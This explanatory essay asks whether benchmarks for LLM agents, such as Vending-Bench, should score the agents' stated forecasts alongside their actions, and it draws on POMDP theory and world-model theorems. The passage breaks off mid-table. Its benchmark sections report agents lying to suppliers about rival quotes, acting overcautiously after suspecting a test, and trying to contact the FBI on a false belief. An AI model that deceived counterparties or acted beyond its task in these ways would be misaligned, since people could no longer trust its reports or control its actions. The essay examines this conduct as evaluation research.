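# Should Benchmarks of Sequential Decisions Score an Agent's Forecasts as Well as Its Actions?

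## What decision benchmarks score and what the proposal would add

A sequential decision benchmark tests an AI agent on a series of actions, each of which may change what the agent sees and can do next. The agent is usually a large language model (LLM) with software tools that let it send email, query a database or place an order. Most of these benchmarks produce an action score, which depends only on what the agent did or on the result. Examples include a success rate, a reward or a cost.

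Critics object that an agent can score well by taking the right action for the wrong reasons. They propose that the agent should also report, during the task, what it believes about the things it cannot see, and forecast what it will observe under each of its hypotheses. The benchmark could then check those forecasts against what happens. How much this would add depends on what an action score already captures. This is easy to see in simulated businesses, because their scores are very simple.

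### A simulated business and its score

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email, waits a few days for delivery, and instructs a sub-agent (a stand-in for a person or robot on site) to fill the machine and set prices. Once a day, the simulator calculates sales from three hidden numbers for each product: base sales, a reference price, and how steeply sales fall as the price rises. It adjusts the result for weekday, month, weather and variety of goods, and adds random noise. Each morning the agent learns only what customers bought. Its score is its final net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices.

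The successor, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and is harsher. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. This kind of score is easy to understand, needs no interpretation by a grader, and leaves models plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, while the best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, ended with $16,484.

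The balance does not measure what the agent believed during the run. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run on the original benchmark, the agent wrongly believed its orders had arrived and sent the sub-agent to stock them. It also believed that ten days without sales meant failure, although the rule concerned ten days of unpaid fees. It then announced that the business was closed and tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found those beliefs by reading the transcript. They also found that Sonnet's highest-scoring run was partly mismanaged, because the agent kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage.

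In a newer case, Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a post by Andon Labs, the model suspected all along that it was in a test. It recalled the Vending-Bench paper, including the three hidden numbers behind each product's sales. When a supplier went bust, it suspected a set-up, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices, and paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result, and the final balance doesn't show how large a part.

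Beliefs that a benchmark doesn't record can matter for judging an agent's conduct as well as its skill. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) documents that GPT-6 Sol, whose average of $14,428 was then the second-best result, lied to suppliers about rival quotes. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs needed evidence of what the model knew before counting a false statement as a lie. Either the true figure had to be in the model's context at the time, or its reasoning had to show deliberate invention.

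A benchmark can measure much more than a final balance and still score only actions. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. The agent can look up prices, stock, sales, reviews and return rates, but it cannot see supplier quality or the true effect of each news event on demand. Besides net worth and days of survival, the study measured how often an agent looked up the relevant evidence before ordering, and which suppliers it chose. Across the LLM runs, agents picked the cheapest supplier 55.6 per cent of the time and the best one 21.5 per cent. The LLM run with the highest net worth, from GPT-5.5, ended at 24,351, compared with 131,510 for a reference policy that could read the simulator's internal data.

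These diagnostics narrow down where the money went, but they do not show whether an agent that bought from the cheapest supplier missed the quality problem or noticed it and thought the saving worthwhile. In *AutoVend*, a benchmark with 20 vending machines, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that such tests judge a business mainly by its accumulated economic result, which alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Four of the five agents in the benchmark earned less than a simple stock-control rule.

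Benchmarks that use real money have the same problem. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each launched five real online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Faisal concludes that the model barely tried, but the profit figure is also consistent with the model having correctly judged that advertising these businesses would lose more than it earned.

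### Hidden states, beliefs and world models

Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both write their tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of acting when the true state of the world is hidden. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including stock, cash, orders in transit and true demand. The agent has a set of possible actions and may receive any of a set of observations, such as a sales report or an empty inbox. Transition probabilities, *T*, give the chance that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a*. Observation probabilities, *Ω*, give the chance that the agent then sees *o*. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history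 does not change these chances. A benchmark adds an objective, such as money at the end of the year.

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a belief state: a probability for every possible hidden state, given everything it has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it in one line:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; \Omega(o_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\,\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

Here *b* is the belief and *t* is the step number. The sum on the right adjusts the old belief for any changes that the action and the passage of time may have caused. The factor *Ω* then shifts probability toward the states that made the new observation likely. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

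Suppose a delivery is late, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the supplier being behind schedule and 0.3 to it having closed. The agent sends an email. A supplier that is behind schedule would reply by the next morning with probability 0.9, and a closed one would send a leftover automatic reply with probability 0.05. No reply arrives by morning. If nothing about the supplier changed overnight, the agent multiplies each initial probability by the chance of no reply, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for a delay and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for closure. Dividing each by their total, 0.355, gives updated probabilities of 0.20 for a delay and 0.80 for closure.

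The 0.7 and 0.3 in this example are probabilities about the current state of the world. The nine in ten and one in twenty are probabilities of how the world will respond, and they come from the agent's world model, which is whatever lets an agent predict what it will observe after given actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the core of a world model as a mapping from a current state and an action to the next state. For a language agent, the prediction can be text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the web page that would follow a click, the output of a terminal command and a user's reply. An agent with a good world model can still have a poor belief state. For example, it may know exactly how closed suppliers behave but have missed the email announcing that this one had closed.

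### Four ways to be right for the wrong reason

Luck is the most familiar. Sales in Vending-Bench contain random noise, and results vary widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs of the original benchmark, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Some of that spread comes from the agent's own inconsistency, which is a fault rather than bad luck. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck, and benchmark builders already do this.

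Averaging over runs does not correct for a memorised routine. An agent that refills the machine every Monday with the same sixty cans, because its training data described a vending business run that way, will do well in every run as long as the routine suits the machine. Warrier and colleagues warn that a high score on reward-based benchmarks in general may come from a memorised policy and not from understanding the environment. Claude Fable 5.2 shows that memory of a benchmark can enter a test, but it placed twelfth, so such memory does not always help.

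Forecasting errors can also cancel out. Suppose a product sells 8 units a day and delivery takes 5 days, so the agent needs 40 units to cover the wait. An agent that expects to sell 10 units a day and wait 4 days also orders 40, which is the right amount even though both forecasts are wrong. If the supplier then announces that deliveries will take 10 days, the agent corrects its delivery forecast but not its sales forecast, and orders 100 units instead of the 80 it needs.

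In the remaining case, a wrong model happens to favour the same action as the right one. Vending-Bench simulates higher sales at weekends. An agent might notice the rise and attribute it to its own habit of refilling the machine on Fridays, as though customers came for fresh stock. It would keep refilling on Fridays, as would an agent with the correct explanation. This match doesn't depend on errors offsetting each other, as it does when errors cancel. The two agents will act alike until circumstances make their models favour different actions, for example when they can only refill on Wednesdays.

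### What a required report would contain

Under the proposal the agent would write down its hypotheses and their probabilities, then a forecast under each hypothesis, and only then act. For the late delivery, one step might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of a reply by tomorrow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is behind schedule | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The supplier has closed | 0.30 | 0.05 |

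*Action: email the supplier, and hold back the cash for a replacement order until tomorrow.*

The middle column gives the agent's stated belief, which may differ from the information that actually steers the agent. The right-hand column gives its predictions under each hypothesis. Together, the two columns imply a 0.645 chance of a reply (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05), a forecast that can be checked against the inbox. They also determine how the agent should update its belief. If no reply comes, the probability of closure should rise from 0.30 to 0.80, so an agent that still reports 0.30 has contradicted its own figures.

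Such a report could expose some wrong reasons more readily than others. The agent with cancelling errors would have to write "10 a day" and "4 days", and the sales notices and delivery dates would soon show that both figures were wrong. The agent with the Friday theory would predict a jump in sales after a Wednesday refill, provided the benchmark asked about Wednesdays. An agent that was merely lucky would get good results, but over many steps its forecasts would be no better than guesses. A memorised routine would be harder to detect, because an agent that has memorised what to do may also have memorised plausible things to say about it.

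The proposal has three versions. In the weakest, the benchmark requires a report and publishes it with the transcript but doesn't score it. Even this may change how the agent performs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself long daily summaries that it never looked up again, and Backlund and Petersson suspect that the act of writing them may have helped it reason. Reports at every message would also be expensive, since one run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and already cost $476 with Claude Opus 5.5. A designer would probably ask for reports only at important decisions.

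The middle version scores the report separately, so each agent gets two results, such as a bank balance and a measure of forecast quality, which readers can weigh as they like. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply-chain test, already requires a weekly rationale and grades it separately from cost.

The strongest version of the proposal combines the forecast score with the action score, in the simplest case as *A* + *λF*, where *A* is the action score, *F* is the forecast score and *λ* is the weight on forecasts. Someone must then decide how many dollars a better forecast is worth, and an agent with less money can rank above one with more. The agent's task also changes, because its bank balance is no longer all that counts. Evidence that stated beliefs are unreliable would therefore seriously weaken the case for a combined score, but would matter little if forecasts were only recorded,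 since readers could discount them.

Researchers disagree about whether to score an agent's forecasts separately from its decisions. Deb and Krishnan argue that final cost cannot distinguish an agent that misread the world from one that read it correctly but failed to act, so they make the agent write down its beliefs. Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables. Taken strictly, that definition leaves little for a separate forecast score to add. Warrier and colleagues want to test world models through behaviour alone. They would let an agent explore an environment and then score how it acts in an altered version, without prescribing a format for what it has learned.

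## Why one action is compatible with many beliefs

A forecast score is worth adding only if an agent's actions don't fully reveal its beliefs. How much they reveal depends on the task, and in a small enough task one can calculate it exactly.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

The classic small task is the tiger problem, which *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) credits to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998). A tiger stands behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. With the usual numbers, given in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), the agent gains 10 for finding the treasure and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

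In a shorter version that is easier to analyse, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent receives two independent reports of the tiger's side, each right with probability 0.85. It then opens a door or leaves, and leaving gives a reward of −1.

If the agent's confidence that a door is safe is *c*, opening it is worth 10*c* − 100(1 − *c*) on average, or 110*c* − 100. Leaving is worth −1. Opening is therefore better than leaving only when 110*c* − 100 > −1, or *c* > 0.9.

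Two agreeing reports are enough to pass that threshold. If both place the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}=\frac{0.7225}{0.745}\approx 0.970$$

The agent opens the right-hand door. If the reports disagree, they cancel out, its confidence returns to 0.5, and it leaves.

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the reports have accuracy *q*. After two agreeing reports, its confidence is *q*² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), which exceeds 0.9 when *q* is more than three times 1 − *q*, or above 0.75. After two conflicting reports, its confidence is 0.5 for any *q* below 1. (If *q* is 1, the agent gives a conflict zero probability, and Bayes' rule is undefined.) Every agent that assumes an accuracy between 0.75 and 1 therefore takes the same action after every possible history.

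Agents that assume report accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 therefore all earn the same action score. Both reports are correct with probability 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they conflict with probability 0.255, so the average score is 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 4.72 per game. Averaging over more games reduces the effect of luck but doesn't separate the three agents, because they take the same action in every game.

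The agents' beliefs still differ widely. When the agent that assumes 0.80 opens a door, it expects to find the tiger one time in 17. The agent that assumes 0.95 expects this one time in 362. The true figure is about one in 33. The benchmark could reveal the difference before an agent opens a door by asking it, after the first report, how likely the second is to agree. The three agents would answer 68, 74.5 and 90.5 per cent. After about 400 games, the observed rate of agreement would normally be close enough to 74.5 per cent to show that the other two answers are wrong.

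An error also lowers the action score in this game only if it crosses the threshold, whatever its size. An agent that assumes 0.70 reaches a confidence of only 0.845 after two agreeing reports, so it always leaves and scores −1. An agent that assumes 0.99 is nearly as far from the truth, but its estimate is too high rather than too low, and it scores the full 4.72.

### Regions of belief

The same thing happens with more states and actions. If *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the payoff of action *a* in that state, the expected payoff of *a* is the sum of *b*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states. The agent picks the action with the largest sum. The beliefs that favour a given action form a region, and an observer who sees the action can infer only that the agent's belief lies in that region. The tiger game has three regions. The agent opens the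 left door if it gives a probability below 0.1 that the tiger is on the left, opens the right door if that probability is above 0.9, and leaves if it is in between.

In a longer task the agent must also weigh what it could gain later, which changes the beliefs at which it should switch actions. *Convex Is Back* (2025) notes that with one step left in the standard tiger problem, the threshold follows from the immediate rewards alone. With no limit on the number of steps, the threshold is generally hard to derive and depends on how accurate the listening is. Even then, an action only narrows the agent's belief to a region.

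When actions are more finely graded, each one is compatible with a smaller range of beliefs. An agent that can order any number of cans reveals more about its expectations than one that can only open a door or leave. But two forecasting errors can still cancel out and produce an order of exactly the right size.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment. The paper considers an environment with *n* fully visible states and *m* actions, and treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely at the outset. Learning which policy, meaning which choice of action in every state, is optimal for some reward then gives an observer exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. This is because the possible policies divide the possible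 environments into *mⁿ* groups of equal size, and the optimal policy identifies the group that contains the actual environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer learns 20 bits, enough to pick out one group in about a million. Fully describing such an environment takes 360 independent probabilities, and each group still contains infinitely many possible environments.

A benchmark may have no reason to measure differences in belief that never change an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties of the world that matter for its purpose. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. Two environments can respond differently to the agent's actions and still be interchangeable if the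 same actions are near-optimal in both for every goal under consideration. A near-optimal agent must distinguish two environments in memory when they share a critical state where the good actions in one are bad in the other.

The phrase "for every goal in the set" matters because beliefs that are interchangeable for one set of goals may not be for another, and people who read a benchmark usually want to know how the agent will do on other tasks. Two small changes to the tiger game can distinguish the three agents. After a single report, an agent's confidence equals the accuracy it assumes the report has. Reducing the tiger's penalty from 100 to 50 lowers the confidence needed to open a door from 0.9 to about 0.82.

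| Task | Agent assumes 0.80 | Agent assumes 0.85 (true) | Agent assumes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports, tiger costs 100 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| One report, tiger costs 100 | leaves, −1 | leaves, −1 | opens, −6.5 |
| One report, tiger costs 50 | leaves, −1 | opens, +1 | opens, +1 |

Nobody has asked these agents for a forecast, and yet the three rows together tell them apart.

### Identical bets, different probabilities

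*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that whether a long list of questions determines an agent's beliefs depends on the kind of questions it contains. Length alone is not enough, although the table might suggest that it is.

Nayebi's agents bet on the outcomes of tests. Each test specifies a fixed series of future actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a hit. At a given point in its history, the agent bets for or against a hit. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet is correct. The predictive state is the set of true hit probabilities for all tests. It serves the same purpose as a belief state but refers only to things the agent could observe.

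By Proposition 1, even perfect bets on every possible test need not reveal the predictive state. The proof uses a world with four hidden states that works like a sealed box. The box holds one card, marked 0 with probability *r* and 1 with probability 1 − *r*. Any action opens the box, and the agent sees the same card at every later step, so the only possible futures are all zeros and all ones. If *r* is above 0.5, the best policy is to bet on a hit whenever all zeros would count as a hit, and against it otherwise. Two agents that follow this policy, one in a world where *r* is 0.6 and the other in a world where *r* is 0.9, will place the same bet on every possible test, even though the chance of seeing zeros is 60 per cent in the first world and 90 per cent in the second.

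Because the list of tests here is complete, this result can't be blamed on a crude game with a few possible histories, as the tiger result could be. Each bet still has a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it shows only whether the agent thinks an event is more likely than not. In the original tiger game the threshold is 0.9, and opening a door shows only that the agent's confidence is higher than that.

Nayebi's agents place their bets through a "report bit", a choice between two symbols that each agent outputs next to its ordinary action and that has no effect on the environment. In the theorems for hidden states, all prediction goes through this bit, and the ordinary actions only carry out the prescribed series. Nayebi justifies the bit by arguing that any agent could privately commit to one of two incompatible plans before acting. That is reasonable for a proof about what an agent must have inside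 it, but in a benchmark a report bit is already a simple forecast. A bank balance contains no such bit, so these theorems describe what an evaluator could learn from an agent that makes yes-or-no predictions. They apply to an ordinary action score only where some ordinary action works as a bet.

### Bets at many thresholds

Theorem 3 of the same paper shows how to recover the probabilities. The evaluator repeats each test several times, and each time the agent chooses between betting on the hit and taking a lottery with a different known chance of winning. If a hit has probability 0.6, a good agent prefers the hit to a lottery with a 55 per cent chance, but prefers a 65 per cent lottery to the hit. With ten lotteries, at 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95, it chooses the hit six times, and the evaluator infers 0.6. In the world where *r* is 0.9, the agent chooses the hit nine times, so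 the lotteries distinguish the two agents that no set of even bets could separate.

For an agent with some imperfections, Nayebi bounds the average squared error of this estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]\;\le\;2\bar\delta_K+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

Here *p* is the true probability of a hit, *p̂* is the share of lotteries to which the agent preferred the hit, and *K* is the number of lotteries. *δ̄* is the agent's average regret, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

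With a single lottery and no regret, the bound is 1/4, which allows a typical error of 0.5. An evaluator could do as well by answering "one half" to everything. With ten lotteries, the bound falls to 1/400, a typical error of 0.05. But an agent with an average regret of 2 per cent could still be off by about 0.2 with ten lotteries, and more lotteries would hardly help, because the regret term makes up nearly all of the bound.

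An agent with a mistaken probability would reveal it in the same way. If it believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.6, it will choose the hit nine times out of ten. On the three lotteries with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, that choice will win less often, on average, than the lottery would. As the lotteries become more finely spaced, the average loss across the series approaches half the square of the error. The full series is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by being honest about its probabilities. Asking the agent to state its probability gives the evaluator the same information in one answer instead of ten, provided that the agent would also bet on the probability it states.

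### What competence at many goals requires

Defenders of action scores make a strong case in reply that the three agents in the tiger game went undetected because the game was narrow, and that an agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals cannot have a badly wrong picture of the world. Textbook results on POMDPs show that an optimal agent can work from a belief state, but not that a good agent must have one. The newer theorems address whether it must.

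Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state, taking a certain action there and ending up in another state, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. They call an agent competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch what it does can work out the transition probabilities of its environment, with an error of at most

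$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

*P* is the true probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and *P̂* is its estimate. The estimate's error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can manage deeper goals.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a supplier delivers on time. The goal is either to press the left button now and then have at most *k* of the next 100 orders arrive on time, or to press the right button now and then have more than *k* arrive on time. A competent agent presses right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large. If it switches at 70, the supplier is on time about 70 per cent of the time. These are again threshold bets, but the agent places them with an ordinary action, and its choice determines which outcome counts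 as success. A hundred orders correspond to a depth of 201, so the evaluator would be able to estimate this supplier's reliability to within 0.05 from an agent with a failure rate *δ* of 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one, while the claim that every competent agent has one rests on the proof.

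Nayebi's Theorem 1 reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, and its regret need only be low on average over the test goals. Like Richens and colleagues, Nayebi assumes here that the agent sees the full state. Theorem 2 covers hidden states but reaches a weaker conclusion. An agent with low average regret on even bets must usually choose the more likely side when the probability is not close to 0.5. Suppose its regret is 2 per cent, and half the tests concern events with a probability above 0.75 or below 0.25. The theorem then implies that it bets on the less likely side in at most 6 per cent of those clear cases. It must have some way of predicting them, and always giving the same answer would not be enough. But by Proposition 1, these bets need not reveal its probabilities.

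*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) recovers the transition probabilities even when the agent cannot see the state. However, Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal and know nothing about the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, the agent would have no way to learn about that world.

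### Why short-sighted goals escape

None of this applies to an agent whose goals end with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about any single transition probability from such an agent, even if it is optimal for every goal of this kind. For example, an agent choosing between two suppliers only has to know which is more likely to deliver by tomorrow. It would make the same choice whether their chances were 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the probability of any given effect could be anything from 0 to 1.

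Longer goals differ because they require the agent to compare combinations of events. Suppose the agent must choose between a plan that needs one delivery on time and a plan that needs three late deliveries in a row. If *p* is the chance that a delivery is on time, the agent should choose the first plan only when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)³, which is true when *p* is above about 0.32. With four late deliveries, the threshold would be about 0.28. Each sequence length gives a new threshold, and the agent's choices across these thresholds narrow down the value of *p*. Cifuentes uses such comparisons to show that goals with two alternatives are enough. This greatly reduces the number of goals on which the agent must be competent, though the number still grows exponentially with depth.

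A task can therefore last for thousands of steps and still be narrow, because its breadth depends on the variety of comparisons it requires. A year of selling drinks may consist largely of the same comparison made every morning.

### Whether real benchmarks qualify

Vending-Bench 2 is a useful case because it is long and its agents can do almost anything. It violates nearly every assumption of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. Its agents have one goal, a high bank balance, and are never tested with a different one. They cannot observe demand or whether a supplier is honest. The theorem also assumes that an agent can reach any state from any other, but a supplier that goes out of business in Vending-Bench 2 does not return.

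Cifuentes's extension to hidden states doesn't fix the argument. The agent can read its bank balance, so the goal concerns something it observes. Cifuentes's proof also depends on the agent having unlimited time, since the optimal policy wanders at random until the right state turns up. A business with a fixed trading period can't do this for long, and Cifuentes warns that a time penalty might make the result false.

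Nayebi's theorems also imply little unless an agent has low regret, and the best agent on Vending-Bench 2 earned only about a quarter of what a strong human strategy is estimated to earn. This figure can't be inserted directly into the formula, because profit is a different measure from the probability of reaching a goal, but a shortfall this large is far from low regret.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give reasons to expect such gaps in general. They prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions based on the current state will fall below any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose standard applies only up to a chosen depth and whose proof uses a small subset of the goals, but it does mean that we shouldn't expect a real agent to be uniformly good. Lu and colleagues add that success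 in realistic web tasks often depends on one step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product, and that an agent can succeed even if its model of everything off its path is completely wrong.

They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch a key and open a door placed at transitions that had passed, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The procedure needs the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, which the builder of a simulated benchmark would have.

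Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail, because they cannot tell whether the agent has a wrong model or has planned badly with a right one. Richens and colleagues concede that their method may underestimate what a poor planner knows. Both methods therefore work best on good agents, whereas the dispute over forecasts is largely about agents that do badly, or do well for reasons nobody can identify. Richens and colleagues also offer a version that recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, but it assumes that the agent acts almost as well as that model allows. An agent that understands its situation but fails to act on it violates that assumption.

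The theory thus supports the critics when a benchmark has one objective and fixed stakes, because agents with very different beliefs can earn the same score indefinitely. Their case weakens with each added goal for which two of those beliefs call for different actions. The designer of a simulated shop could add such goals by asking the same agent to maximise profit in one run and never to run out of stock in another, or by changing the cost of a wasted order. The altered environments that Warrier and colleagues propose would have a similar effect. With enough variety, and an agent good enough to meet the theorems' conditions, a separate forecast score would add little information about the agent's beliefs about how the environment works, but it could still add a great deal in a benchmark that scores only the bank balance.

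## Whether knowing the environment and acting well go together in language model agents

The theorems that tie good action to an accurate world model apply to agents that perform nearly optimally on many goals. Language model agents rarely do, so only experiments can show whether those that know their environment better also act better in it. Researchers have quizzed agents after a task, trained them with false observations, and asked them both factual questions and questions about what to do at the same moment. They found a weaker link between knowledge and action than either side of the dispute over forecasts might hope.

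### A quiz after the task

The most direct way to find out what an agent knows is to let it act in a small world and then quiz it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, did this with a method called Task2Quiz. It uses text games, in which an agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "open the chest". They generated 30 game worlds of 3 to 20 rooms and locked some of the doors and containers. For each world, a program chose a small set of tasks that, if all completed, would take the agent to every room and object it could reach. There were 224 tasks in all. The agent then took a quiz with its record of play still available. The 1,967 questions covered where things are, which rooms connect, the direction from one room to another, which key fits which lock, and whether a door or box is open, closed or locked.

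| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Whole quiz (%) | Where things are (%) | Which rooms connect (%) | Directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 |

GPT-5.1 completed the most tasks but scored lowest on the quiz. Qwen3-32B, the weakest agent, completed half as many tasks but scored highest on the quiz, so on the face of it, it understood its surroundings better than GPT-5.1 did.

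The marking scheme makes that conclusion doubtful, because the correct answer to a question depends on what the agent did. Each question has a checkpoint, the least an agent must have done to find out the answer. For example, an agent must have entered the kitchen to know that the apple is there. If it did, the correct answer is "the kitchen", and otherwise the only correct answer is "non-answerable". This rule is meant to keep agents from losing marks for things they had no chance to see, but it also lets them gain marks for those things by answering "non-answerable".

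Suppose there are 20 questions about a world. One agent visits every room, so it could answer all 20, and it gets 12 right. Another agent visits half the rooms, so it can't answer ten of the questions. It recognises that eight of those are unanswerable and gets five of the other ten right. The second agent scores higher, with 13 out of 20, although it knows only five facts about the world to the first agent's 12.

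The quiz's unanswerable questions very likely favoured Qwen3-32B, which completed a third of its tasks and so had probably seen less of each world than GPT-5.1. The published scores fit this explanation. Qwen3-32B leads GPT-5.1 by 18 points on which rooms connect and by 13 on directions, but by less than one point on where things are and which key fits which lock. It also leads by 8 points on whether things are open or locked, where all the models did badly. When Liu and colleagues separated answerable from unanswerable questions, they found that agents often earned their marks on connections and directions by answering "non-answerable" about rooms they had not covered. For the location of objects, agents had usually seen the evidence. With an added memory system, Qwen3-32B completed only 18.30 per cent of tasks and got the highest quiz score in the study, 60.29.

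The same effect may explain another of the study's findings. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the largest, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor proxy for understanding. But a larger world has more rooms to miss, and each missed room replaces some hard questions with easy ones, which may have kept the quiz score up.

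One result doesn't depend on comparing agents. GPT-5.1 succeeded at most of its tasks without a good picture of the environment. It completed two-thirds of a set of tasks designed to take it everywhere in the environment, but got half of a quiz about that environment wrong, even though it could consult its own record of play. It scored 36 per cent on whether things were open, closed or locked, which an agent often discovers only by trying them.

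Any benchmark that scores an agent's forecasts on its own run has a similar weakness. A vending agent that never tries a new supplier or changes a price will find its inbox easy to predict. Asking every agent about the same recorded run would remove this advantage, but the benchmark would no longer test what each agent finds out for itself.

### Training on true, mismatched and random predictions

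Models differ in many ways besides what they know about a game, so comparing them can't show whether knowledge causes success. A better experiment changes what one model learns about the world and keeps the rest of its training the same. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, which audits a popular kind of training. The model reads what has happened so far and the action an agent has just taken, reasons about the effect, and predicts what the agent will observe next. It gets a reward if the prediction is close to the real observation. Models trained this way do become better agents, and their developers have credited the improvement to a better understanding of how the world works.

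The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 20,000 recorded steps, it wrote eight predictions, and the training made those with higher rewards more likely. There were three versions:

- With true targets, a prediction earned 1 if its meaning was close enough to what really happened next, and 0 otherwise.
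- With mismatched targets, the scoring was the same, but the target was a real observation from some other step in the training data.
- With coin-flip rewards, each prediction earned 1 or 0 at random, so the reward carried no information about the world or about the prediction.

Afterwards, another language model judged each trained model's forecasts on 1,200 new steps. The agents also attempted every household task 64 times. In one setting they could choose from a list of available actions, and in the other they had to write a valid command themselves.

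| Training | Forecasts correct (%) | Success per attempt, with list (%) | Solved at least once in 64, with list (%) | Success per attempt, no list (%) | Solved at least once in 64, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
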